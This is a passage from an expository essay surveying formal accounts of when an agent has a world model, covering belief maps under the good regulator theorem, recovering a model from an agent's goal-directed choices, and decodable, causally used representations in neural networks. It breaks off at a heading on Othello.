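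The thermostat described at the start, which switches on below 20 degrees, alternates forever between (off, 20) and (on, 19), so these two pairs form a regulating set. The largest one within the range from 18 to 21 degrees has six pairs:

- (on, 18), (on, 19) and (on, 20)
- (off, 19), (off, 20) and (off, 21)

An observer can turn any regulating set *R* into a belief map by letting *ψ*(*x*) be the set of all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. On the smaller set, "on" means the room is at 19 degrees and "off" means it is at 20. On the larger set, "on" means 18, 19 or 20, and "off" means 19, 20 or 21. The larger set also shows why the definition allows forgetting. If the thermostat is on and receives "cold", the room must have gone from 18 to 19, since from 19 or 20 it would have reached at least 20. But the thermostat stays on, and "on" again means 18, 19 or 20, because its two states can't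 also record the more exact information.

Lemma 3.2 of the paper states that *R* is forward-closed if and only if this *ψ* is a consistent belief map, with the real environment as the model. The proof rewrites one condition as the other:

1. *R* is forward-closed. For every pair (*x*, *y*) in *R*, the environment moves to *y′* and sends *s*, where (*y′*, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *r*(*x*)), and the new pair (*u*(*x*, *s*), *y′*) is also in *R*.
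2. By the definition of *ψ*, the pair (*x*, *y*) is in *R* exactly when *y* is in *ψ*(*x*). The first statement therefore means that for every *x* and every *y* in *ψ*(*x*), the new state *y′* is in *ψ*(*u*(*x*, *s*)).
3. Now fix *x* and *s*, and collect the new states *y′* that arise from those *y* in *ψ*(*x*) that send *s*. The second statement says that this whole collection lies inside *ψ*(*u*(*x*, *s*)).
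4. The collection is update(*ψ*(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*), so the third statement is the consistency condition.

Each step also works in reverse, which proves both directions.

A normative map *φ* gives, for each state of the agent, the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal. The agent is a subjective good regulator if it has a consistent belief map *ψ* such that *ψ*(*x*) is contained in *φ*(*x*) for every *x* and at least one *ψ*(*x*) is non-empty. An observer can then interpret the agent as always believing that its goal is satisfied. By Theorem 3.4, an agent is a good regulator, with sets *G* and *R*, if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with the corresponding *φ* and *ψ*. The consistency of *ψ* corresponds to *R* being forward-closed, the existence of a non-empty *ψ*(*x*) corresponds to *R* being non-empty, and the containment of *ψ*(*x*) in *φ*(*x*) corresponds to *R*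 being contained in *G*.

So an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment. The theorem does not require the controller to run without input once it is on target, as the internal model principle does, or to observe everything it controls. It also covers an animal that regulates only its own temperature. If that temperature is healthy, *φ*(*x*) contains every state of the environment, and otherwise it is empty. The belief map is still about the environment, so the animal has a model of its environment in this sense.

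### The doorstop and the detective

The theorem covers so many systems partly because it requires so little of a model. A device with a single state, to which an observer attributes the belief "any phase", has a consistent belief map for the railway signal. Red narrows the possibilities to {1, 2} and green to {3, 0}. Both sets are contained in {0, 1, 2, 3}, so the map is consistent even though the device retains no information about the signal. Any other device also has a consistent belief map if the observer attributes this belief to all of its states.

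Virgo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doorstop, which has only one state and keeps a door open merely by being there. The theorem still applies to it. The observer attributes to the doorstop the belief that the world is in *R*, and the reasoning that if the world is in *R* now, it will be in *R* at the next step, so the belief never needs to change. *R* may be a very complicated set, but none of that complexity comes from the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously.

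They put a detective at the other extreme, who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. Her beliefs depend on her state, her state depends on what she has found, and both affect what she does next. Her belief map should therefore reflect what she knows about the case. They describe such an agent as highly "intertwined" with its environment, and they place many of the simple robots of artificial life research between her and the doorstop. They do not define a measure of intertwinedness. They argue only that any theorem under which every good regulator has a model must accommodate the doorstop somehow, and that theirs does so by allowing trivial models.

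This defence seems reasonable, but it means that the useful information is in the belief map, not in the fact that one exists. The three boxes in the yard illustrate this. The cable holds the last colour it received. An observer can read red as {1, 2} and green as {3, 0}, and this map passes because, whatever the cable receives next, the updated set fits inside the set assigned to its new colour. Each position of the paper strip corresponds to a single phase, so the strip's belief is always certain, and no input affects it. The wheel's belief is also always certain, but its camera can correct it. None of these maps is trivial in the way the doorstop's is, so anyone who rejects the cable as a model needs another reason, perhaps that its belief depends only on the last signal, or that its lamp would fail as soon as the signal did.

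### What the observer chooses and what is a fact

The approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described an "intentional stance" in which people predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, the stance is appropriate if it gives better predictions than the laws governing the system's physical parts. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo instead assume that the system's physical workings are already known, and ask whether the beliefs in question can be consistently attributed to its states. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of the same research programme, interprets only a system's outward behaviour, without referring to its internal states.

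According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer has to choose which part of the world to treat as the agent, what the agent is supposed to achieve, and how. In the thermostat example, the choice between two regulating sets decided whether "on" meant 19 degrees or a range of three temperatures. Their definitions also treat agent and environment almost symmetrically, so with small adjustments an observer could make the room the agent. On the smaller regulating set, a temperature of 20 would then be the room's belief that the thermostat is off. Hardly anyone would want to attribute that belief to a room, but their reason would not come from the equations.

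Once the observer has chosen, however, she can be wrong. Suppose she attributes to the thermostat the beliefs {18, 19, 20} and {19, 20, 21}, but the room cools by two degrees per step. From (off, 19) the room falls to 17, which is in neither set, so the attribution fails. Whether a given map satisfies the consistency condition depends on how the agent updates and on the model the observer has attributed to it. If that model is meant to be the real environment, it also depends on how the environment behaves. These are empirical matters. Whether this is enough to make the attributed beliefs themselves facts is a further dispute, which depends on how easily one can find such maps.

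Virgo and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, so that no single choice matters. Another is to score the choices numerically and prefer those with the best scores. A third, drawn from biology, is to let the good set contain all the states in which an organism still exists. This would leave the observer the least freedom in choosing a living thing's goal, though she would still have to decide where the organism ends and when it has ceased to exist.

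### Internal models as belief maps

In their work on the internal model principle, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the structural definition leads to this one, at least for systems without inputs. The observer interprets each state of the model as the belief that the target is in one of the target states mapped to it.

On the twelve-hour dial, for example, an observer can interpret 5 as the belief that the hour is 5 or 17. After one tick the dial is at 6, which stands for 6 or 18, the hours that follow 5 and 17. Similarly, once the error is zero, the observer can interpret the heater's setting of 8 as the belief that the heat loss is 8.

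The clock's blocks move exactly onto one another, but not every system's blocks do. Suppose a wagon rolls down one of two sidings, one place at a time, until it reaches the buffers and stays there. A model that records only which siding the wagon is on commutes with the wagon's movement. Someone who reasoned from the full dynamics would soon conclude that the wagon had reached the buffers, yet the model's state still stands for "anywhere on this siding". Baltieri and colleagues use a version of filtering that does not allow forgetting, so they change the dynamics they attribute to the model. Under the changed dynamics, the target may be, after each step, in any state that the model does not distinguish from the true one. Every internal model of a system without inputs then has a consistent filtering interpretation.

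Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor sort of filtering. A model of a system without inputs must also run without inputs, so observations never affect its beliefs. The blurring makes this consistent, because no observation could narrow a belief that already covers a whole block. The beliefs are also disjoint, since each target state belongs to only one block. The observer of the railway signal could not work under these restrictions, because she needs the colours to narrow four candidates to one, and her beliefs overlap, with phase 1 appearing in three of the seven. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that filtering is the more general notion, and that the control-theoretic definition is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. A controller that satisfies the internal model principle has beliefs of this limited kind, although it may also have other interpretations.

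### Goals and the free energy principle

A system that only updates beliefs is a reasoner and not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo add goals by means of partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent earns rewards that depend on its actions and on a hidden state that it can only infer. For each possible belief, the theory of these processes gives an action that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A machine has an interpretation as an agent if it meets two conditions:

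- Its states carry beliefs about the hidden state that follow Bayes' rule, taking its own actions into account.
- In every state, it takes the action that is optimal for the belief at that state.

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that a hidden switch is in the first of two positions. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise.

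The rewards are part of the observer's interpretation, and the machine never receives them. Its actions need not have any effect either. An observer could consistently interpret the notched wheel as believing that it drives the signal, because the signal advances whenever the wheel turns, even though no mechanism lets the wheel drive the signal. Requiring the actions to be optimal rules out many combinations of belief and goal, but not trivial goals, since a constant reward makes every action equally good.

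Biehl and Virgo's agents have to update their beliefs exactly, but the free energy principle allows approximate inference. Parts of its literature define a synchronisation map, which is close to an interpretation map. For each sensory state of an organism, there is an average internal state and an average external state. The synchronisation map takes an internal state, finds the sensory state for which it is the average, and returns the average external state for that sensory state. If a pattern of activity in an animal typically occurs when its skin is warm, and its skin is typically warm when it is 30 degrees outside, the map sends that pattern to 30 degrees. The theory then treats the pattern as encoding a bell-shaped distribution centred on 30 degrees.

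In their 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues point out that such a map sends internal states to distributions over external ones, as an interpretation map does. The main difference is that writers on the free energy principle derive the model from the long-run statistics of the organism and its actual surroundings, so it cannot differ from the true environment in the way that an attributed model can. The 2025 paper adds that the synchronisation map arises from a stationary state, in which those statistics no longer change, much as a belief map arises from a forward-closed set. Virgo and colleagues say that their theorem came partly from trying to remove the technical assumptions from one version of the principle, but they do not know whether the two are related in any precise way.

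## A model as what can be recovered from an agent's choices

An observer who attributes beliefs to a machine must know its internal states, and several sets of beliefs may fit them equally well. If the machine can be given tasks, she can instead observe which ones it chooses. Suppose a robot works the levers in a railway yard, and one lever is so stiff that a pull moves the points with probability 0.7. The observer can't look inside the robot, but she can offer it a choice between two tasks, one of which is easier only if the probability is high enough, and see which it picks. If she can work out the probability from a series of such choices, the robot must carry information about the lever in some form.

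*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of tasks, an outsider can reconstruct how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The paper presents this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one. Engineers can train agents without building an explicit model into them, but by the theorem, any such agent that becomes general enough has a model anyway. One advantage of this approach is that its premise is about competence, which people can measure without knowing how the agent works.

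The idea of deriving beliefs from choices is older. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility according to a unique set of probabilities. These probabilities need not be correct. Richens and colleagues point out that even an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing may be described by some probabilities and a utility function. They assume that the agent is competent, rather than that its preferences are consistent, and this ties the recovered probabilities to the real environment.

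### Environments, goals and margins

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, and no rewards. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. This last condition, which makes the environment "communicating", rules out permanent damage, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that might snap the lever off.

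A simple goal consists of a set of states, or state-action pairs, and a time at which the agent must reach one of them: now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, and the agent satisfies it by achieving any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. Its best choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed.

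An agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues require the agent's probability of success on every composite goal up to depth *n* to be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. If the failure margin *δ* is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time.

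### Finding a probability by questioning

To find the probability for the stiff lever, the observer gives the robot orders that each offer two options. The robot may ring a bell and then move the points in at most *k* of its next ten pulls, or blow a whistle and then move them in more than *k*. Between pulls, it resets the points and returns to the lever. The robot can't influence how many pulls succeed, and its first action commits it to one option, so it should choose the likelier one.

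| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | whistle |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | whistle |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | bell |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | bell |

An optimal robot switches from the whistle to the bell between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, which happens only if the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. The algorithm takes the first *k* at which the robot rings the bell, subtracts one half and divides by the number of pulls, which gives 0.65. With a hundred pulls, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The observer needs only the robot's first action in response to each order, so she can stop the robot before it touches the lever. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives her all the transition probabilities.

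A robot that falls short of the best choice may switch from the whistle to the bell at the wrong *k*, but the margin *δ* limits how far off the switch can be. With *δ* = 0.2, the robot must still blow the whistle at *k* = 6, because it needs a chance of success of at least 80 per cent of 0.65, or 0.52, and ringing the bell would give it only 0.35. With *δ* = 0.5, either action is acceptable at *k* = 6 and at *k* = 7, so the first bell may come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate may be a tenth higher or lower than before.

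Theorem 1 states the general result. For any agent that meets the requirement at depth *n* > 1, one can obtain an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P* from its choices, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

Ten pulls correspond to depth 21, since each pull takes two sub-goals and the bell or whistle takes one. For the stiff lever and an optimal robot, the bound is then about 0.145. With a thousand pulls, or depth 2,001, it falls to about 0.015. At that depth, even a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate would reveal the probability to within 0.046, because one option is almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail for nearly every value of *k*, so even a very lax standard rules out the wrong choice. When *δ* is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster and is of the order of *δ*/√*n* plus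 1/*n*.

Rare events are harder to recover. "No jams in ten pulls" is the better bet whenever the lever's chance of jamming on each pull is below about 0.067. An optimal robot would therefore answer every ten-pull order the same way whether the lever never jams or jams on average once in twenty pulls. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or imperfect success need to learn only the more common transitions.

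### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Their agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each length. The researchers then queried the agents with goals of different depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The mean errors for the shortest and longest records were as follows.

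| Depth of goals | Error after 500 steps | Error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals improved the estimates up to a depth of about 100 and made little difference after that. The remaining error probably came from the agents, because questioning an agent cannot recover what it has not learned. Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals at a given average failure rate, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth they could handle.

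Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement for any useful margin. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, which suggests that the method tolerates more failure than the proof allows. However, the agents were model-based, in that each estimated the transition probabilities from its records and planned with them, although the algorithm had no access to these estimates. The experiment therefore shows that questioning can recover a model that the researchers built into the agent, but it does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

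### Agents that look one step ahead

Suppose the robot only receives orders about the next step, such as "move the points now", and can choose between two levers. If it is optimal and pulls the first lever, that lever is at least as likely to work as the second. But both might work nine times out of ten, or one time in ten. Theorem 2 states that an observer can learn nothing about the size of any single transition probability from even a perfect agent for such goals. In the proof, Richens and colleagues imagine an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any choices the observer records are compatible with any value of the probability.

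One-step orders don't include the choice between the bell and the whistle. With longer goals, the robot first commits to one option and then tries the same lever either way, so its choice depends on how that lever behaves. This dependence also distinguishes the result from the good regulator theorem, under which a constant response can count as a model.

### Randomising agents and hidden states

A robot could avoid revealing anything by tossing a coin between the bell and the whistle. The chances of the two options add up to one, so it would succeed half the time on every order. No agent can do better than succeed every time, so the robot is always within a margin of 0.5. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided *δ* is below one half. Such an agent must favour the better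 option whenever the two chances are far enough apart, so the observer can look for the point where its preference changes. The bound is somewhat weaker than for an agent that does not randomise. With a thousand pulls of the stiff lever and *δ* = 0.2, it is about 0.022 instead of 0.016.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent has to handle. The choice between "at most 6" and "more than 6" successes in ten pulls involves 1,024 sequences of successes and failures. For agents that do not randomise, offering two sequences at a time is enough. For example, the robot might choose between ten successes in a row, which have a probability of about 0.028, and a run of failures. Two failures in a row have a probability of 0.09 and three have 0.027, so an optimal robot prefers two failures to ten successes but ten successes to three failures. These two choices place the probability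 of success on a single pull between about 0.70 and 0.75. The error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, and the number of goals at a given depth grows exponentially, rather than doubly exponentially as in the original version.

The result extends to partial observation. Suppose the robot is blindfolded and can't tell where it is. The goal sets no deadline, so if the robot moves about and pulls levers at random, it will eventually have pulled the stiff one ten times. A supervisor who can see the yard counts the successes. The robot can therefore do as well as any sighted one if it chooses correctly between the bell and the whistle, which requires knowing only the probability. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and points out that it depends on stating the goals in terms of real states, so that an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what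 the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on their own future observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so success at these bets doesn't reveal the hidden transition probabilities. But success does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for different bets, such as "red after red" and "red after green" for an agent that bets on the railway signal. Nayebi therefore concludes that when states are hidden, an agent still needs a representation, but an outsider can't always recover the workings of the environment.

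For fully observed environments, Nayebi replaces the margin on every goal with a limit on average failure. A robot that tosses a coin at *k* = 6 loses about 23 per cent of the best success rate, while one that does so at *k* = 2 loses half. A robot with a low average loss can therefore choose at random mainly near the point where it should switch. Limiting the average is a more realistic requirement, but it gives a weaker guarantee. One term in the error bound is proportional to the average loss and does not shrink as the number of pulls grows, because a robot that does well on average can still be quite wrong about a few levers.

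### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

An earlier theorem by two of the same researchers varies the environment instead of the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it can still make good decisions after someone changes the conditions it learned in.

Suppose a worker in the yard decides each morning whether to cover the grain wagons. Covering them costs 1 and wet grain costs 4, so she should cover them if the chance of water is above 0.25. She normally consults a barometer. If she ignores it after learning that someone has fixed the needle at "storm", her decision shows that she does not treat the reading as a cause of rain. Now suppose the barometer is out of sight and a damaged pipe will soak the wagons with probability *q*, whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is *r*, the total chance of water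 is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. As with the bell and the whistle, the point at which her best decision changes reveals a probability. If she starts covering the wagons once *q* passes 0.0625, *r* must be 0.2.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, optimal decisions under every mixture of such interventions determine the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that influence the outcome. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causes. When the loss from suboptimal decisions is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under such interventions.

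The theorem covers only problems in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment on which the outcome depends. This includes the worker's problem, because covering a wagon doesn't change the weather, but excludes that of the robot with the lever. The best decision must also depend on the conditions. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as those in which a variable affects how widely the outcomes vary but not their average.

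According to Richens and colleagues, the two theorems together imply that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to changed conditions than to pursue new goals. If the state of the yard includes both the barometer reading and the rain, an agent can use the transition probabilities to predict both for tomorrow without knowing which causes which. These probabilities are enough for planning towards new goals in an unchanged yard, but an agent that has to cope with a stuck needle also needs to know the causal direction.

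### How general the agent has to be

Requiring success on every composite goal up to a given depth is very demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, a reply to the theorem, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose their actions from the goal and the present state alone. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, for any margin below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it falls outside that margin. This can happen because small losses compound. A robot that does 95 per cent as well as the best one on a single task does less than half as well if it has to succeed fourteen times in a row. Richens and colleagues say that any margin below 1 allows an arbitrarily accurate model if the depth is large enough, but an imperfect agent of this kind cannot keep the same margin at every depth.

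This objection applies more to the theorem as stated than to its proof, which uses only about *n* composite goals for each transition, all of the same depth. An agent can succeed at these and still fail at others. But even the small test environment has 2,000 transitions (combinations of state, action and next state), and the goals are peculiar. Nobody is likely to train a robot to move the points in at most six of ten pulls, and a robot could run a yard very well without being able to judge how likely that outcome is. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but leave finding them to later work.

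Lu and colleagues propose assessing an agent one transition at a time. They use goals whose best success rate depends on a single transition probability, and prove an error bound for the transitions on which the agent does well. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper, which supports their view that an agent's knowledge is piecemeal. However, their procedure requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance, so it can audit an agent in a known environment but can't discover how an unknown environment works. It also keeps only the transitions for which that value lies within the range implied by the agent's choices, so some of the accuracy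 among the approved transitions comes from the selection.

In the same paper, Lu and colleagues prove that whenever an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. Suppose the robot behaves as if the lever worked with probability 0.4, and so first rings the bell at *k* = 4. An observer who assumed that the robot was competent would wrongly conclude that the probability was 0.4. At *k* = 5, the robot would ring the bell and succeed 15 per cent of the time, when it could have succeeded 85 per cent of the time by blowing the whistle. The observer therefore needs independent evidence that the agent succeeds.

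Alternatively, she can try to recover the agent's own model. Richens and colleagues show that the same questions recover it if she assumes only that the agent does well by that model's standards. The figure 0.4 is then a correct report of what the robot believes about the lever. This method is closer to Savage's, although it requires only the agent's chosen action and not a ranking of all the alternatives. However, it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

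### What "contain" means

The observer can use the questions to recover transition probabilities, but not the mechanism that produces them. The robot would make the same choices whether the stiff lever fails because of rust or a weak spring. The observer also has to know the states and actions in advance, since her orders refer to them.

Nayebi points out that transition probabilities also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose the first lever works with probability 0.7 and a second with probability 0.6, and the agent has just pulled the first and seen it fail. If frost affects both levers, so that the second works only when the first does, the second would have failed too. But if the second happens to work whenever the first fails, it would have worked. Both cases are consistent with the same two probabilities, so a robot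 that knows only these probabilities cannot tell which case it is in.

The conference proceedings list the paper under a different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Need" might suggest that the agent plans by consulting a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it. "Contain", the verb in the other title, is more accurate if it means that the agent's responses to goals carry enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics. It is misleading if it suggests that some part of the agent corresponds to the environment, because very different internal workings, including perhaps an enormous lookup table, could produce the same responses.

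The observer turns the robot's switch from whistle to bell into a probability, but she uses the same algorithm for every agent and every environment that meets the assumptions. If the binomial arithmetic gives 0.7 for one lever and 0.2 for another, the difference comes only from the robot's choices. She therefore has much less freedom to supply the model herself than when she attributes beliefs to the states of a machine.

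The three boxes in the yard cannot take orders, so the theorem does not apply to any of them, including the one with the notched wheel. Nor does it apply to a thermostat, which has only one task. An agent that does take orders may know more than its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn an accurate model and still plan so badly with it that it fails many of its goals. An inspector might then recover little of the model from the agent's choices and would have to examine its internal states.

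## A model as something decodable inside the agent and used by it

Taken literally, "contains a model" is a claim about the inside of a system. It seems to require that someone who examines the system's internal states can read the model from them, and that the model contributes to what the system does. Suppose the inspector opens the robot that works the stiff lever and finds a dial that points to 0.7. She can now read the probability from the dial instead of inferring it from the robot's choices between bell and whistle. But if nothing connects the dial to the robot's arm, the robot would choose the same way whatever the dial showed, so the dial would meet only the first requirement.

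*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an imaginary creature that calls out next moves during a game of Othello, nearly all of them legal. An observer then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches the current position in the game. It is natural to conclude that the creature keeps track of the board and bases its calls on the seeds. One could test this by moving a seed and checking whether the next call changes.

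### World, input, internal state and output

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) turn this idea into a definition. They do not think perfect performance is enough for a system to count as having a model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a long table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition has five parts, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner.

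| Symbol | Meaning | Vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the living room |
| X | the network's input | camera images |
| Z | the network's internal state partway through | activations at some layer |
| Y | the output | signals to the motors |
| M | the model | the robot's place on a floor plan |

An observation function *α* turns the world into input, the first part of the network, *f*₁, turns input into internal state, and the second part, *f*₂, turns internal state into output. Z contains the model M if there is a readout *g* from Z to M and a modelling function *φ* from W to M such that

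*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*)))

for every state *w* of the world. This is another commuting square. One route goes from the room straight to a mark on the floor plan. The other photographs the room, runs the image through the first part of the network and reads the robot's place from the activations.

Both *g* and *φ* must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Otherwise she could choose any *g* and define *φ* as its output. Researchers call a trained readout a probe, and they usually make it linear, so it can only add up activations with fixed weights. When the world has no exact mathematical description, the definition allows any *φ* that a person can easily understand, such as "where the robot is".

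The square has no arrow for time, so a network can satisfy the definition by representing where the robot is, even if it cannot work out where a left turn would take it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg restrict themselves to states of the world and leave the effects of actions for later work.

### Models that come for free

Even with simple functions, a model can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons. For example, a small network might receive the last two colours of the railway signal and output the next one.

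| Earlier colour | Latest colour | Same? | Next colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | yes | green |
| red | green | no | green |
| green | green | yes | red |
| green | red | no | red |

A model is *learned* if no function as simple as the probe can read it directly from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a theorem by Floris Takens to show why this matters. Suppose a system's state consists of *n* numbers that change smoothly, and an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings together form a faithful copy of the system's states. A pendulum has two variables, angle and velocity, so five successive angles are enough. Finding a faithful copy of the pendulum's motion in the activations of a network that learned to predict the next angle therefore does not show that the network discovered velocity, because the copy was already in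 the data.

The signal gives a simple version of this. If red is 1 and green is −1, the four rows of the table are the corners of a square, and the signal moves through them in order. A researcher who found that square inside the network would have found only information already contained in the two input colours.

No linear function of the two inputs can show whether the colours are the same. Suppose *a* · earlier + *b* · latest + *c* were positive when the colours matched and negative when they differed. Its values for red-red and green-green add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be positive. Its values for the two mixed pairs also add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be negative as well, which is impossible. A network with a unit that shows "same" has therefore computed something that no linear function could read from the inputs.

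Simple statistics on which words occur together in language data already give a rough linear picture of geography and social relations. So, according to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, researchers who find a linear map of the world's cities in a language model would need further work to show that the network learned it.

A probe with many parameters can also succeed by memorising. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. For example, a researcher gives every word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe does as well on these as on real grammatical categories, its success is little evidence about the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function and testing whether a probe can still decode the model.

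A model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. If a network's task is to report the sentiment of a review, the sentiment in its internal states is not emergent, because the output already gives it. In the yard, the next colour is not emergent either, since it is the output. "Same" is emergent, because each next colour follows one matching pair and one mixed pair, so the output doesn't show whether the pair matched.

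These two conditions rule out the cable, which belief maps gave no reason to reject. The cable's state is a colour, which anyone can read from its input and from the lamp. The notched wheel passes because its position gives the phase, which neither the current camera image nor the lamp reveals. But the paper strip also passes, because its position gives the phase too. The definition places no condition on how the position changes from one step to the next, so it does not distinguish the wheel, which is a mechanism, from the strip, which is a list.

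### Models that do no work

The third condition is that the model be *causal*, meaning that the agent uses it to produce its output. Suppose two networks in the yard both compute whether the last two colours are the same. Network A outputs the opposite of the latest colour if they are the same, and repeats the latest colour if they differ. Network B ignores the result and always outputs the opposite of the earlier colour. Both networks are right every time, and a probe can decode the result from either, but only network A uses it.

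To state the condition, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg pick out some aspect of the output with a function *h*, and require a function *φ*₂ such that

*φ*₂(*g*(*z*)) = *h*(*f*₂(*z*)).

The model's value must therefore determine that aspect of the output. If it determines the whole output, the model is causally complete. They recommend checking the equation on internal states that no input produces, because ordinary inputs may not reveal how two networks differ. For example, let M consist of "same" and the latest colour. M determines the output of both networks on the four ordinary inputs, so the equation holds for both. The networks differ only when someone changes the internal state by hand.

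One network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of the review. Holding the neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and holding it at another made it write negative text. The neuron causally affects the sentiment of the text, but it is not complete, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

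The task alone doesn't determine whether a network works like A or like B. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) study when a network would form such intermediate variables. They define a network as having learned a world model if its representation recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to some simple transformation. Good performance cannot guarantee this, since many sets of hidden variables fit the same data equally well. They therefore assume that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and measure complexity by degree, the largest number of variables that a formula multiplies together. In the yard, "opposite of the earlier colour" has degree 1. Computing "same" and the latest colour, then combining them, has a total degree of 5.

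Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single task the direct solution is never the more complex of the two. With many tasks, a shared representation can become simpler overall, once the total savings across tasks exceed the square of the number of hidden variables. Varied tasks also matter in the repaired good regulator theorem and in the work of Richens and colleagues. However, Zhang and colleagues' result depends on the assumed preference and on this measure of complexity.

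### Swapping one internal state for another

Causal abstraction is a general account of when a simple description captures how a complicated system works. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out a version for causal models in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed the idea into a theory of interpreting neural networks. The researcher writes a high-level causal model, with a few variables and rules for how they affect one another, and matches each variable with a part of the network. The high-level model describes the network if intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matched part.

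In the yard, the high-level model might be "if the last two colours are the same, change from the latest colour, and otherwise keep it". The researcher matches its variable "same" with one unit of the network. A common test, the interchange intervention, goes as follows:

1. Run the network on red, green. The colours differ, and the output is green.
2. Run it on red, red, and record the value of the matched unit, which now stands for "same".
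3. Run it on red, green again, but overwrite the unit with the recorded value and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Work out what the high-level model predicts. The latest colour is green and "same" is now true, so the colour should change to red.
5. Compare. Network A outputs red, as predicted. Network B still outputs green.

One swap is not enough to test whether a network uses the variable. There are sixteen ways to pair an input to run with an input to copy from, and eight of them leave "same" unchanged. Network B agrees with the high-level model in exactly those eight cases, so its 50 per cent success rate is no evidence that it uses the variable. The test also depends on limiting which parts of a network a researcher may match with a variable, because unrestricted matches are much easier to find.

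### The Othello board

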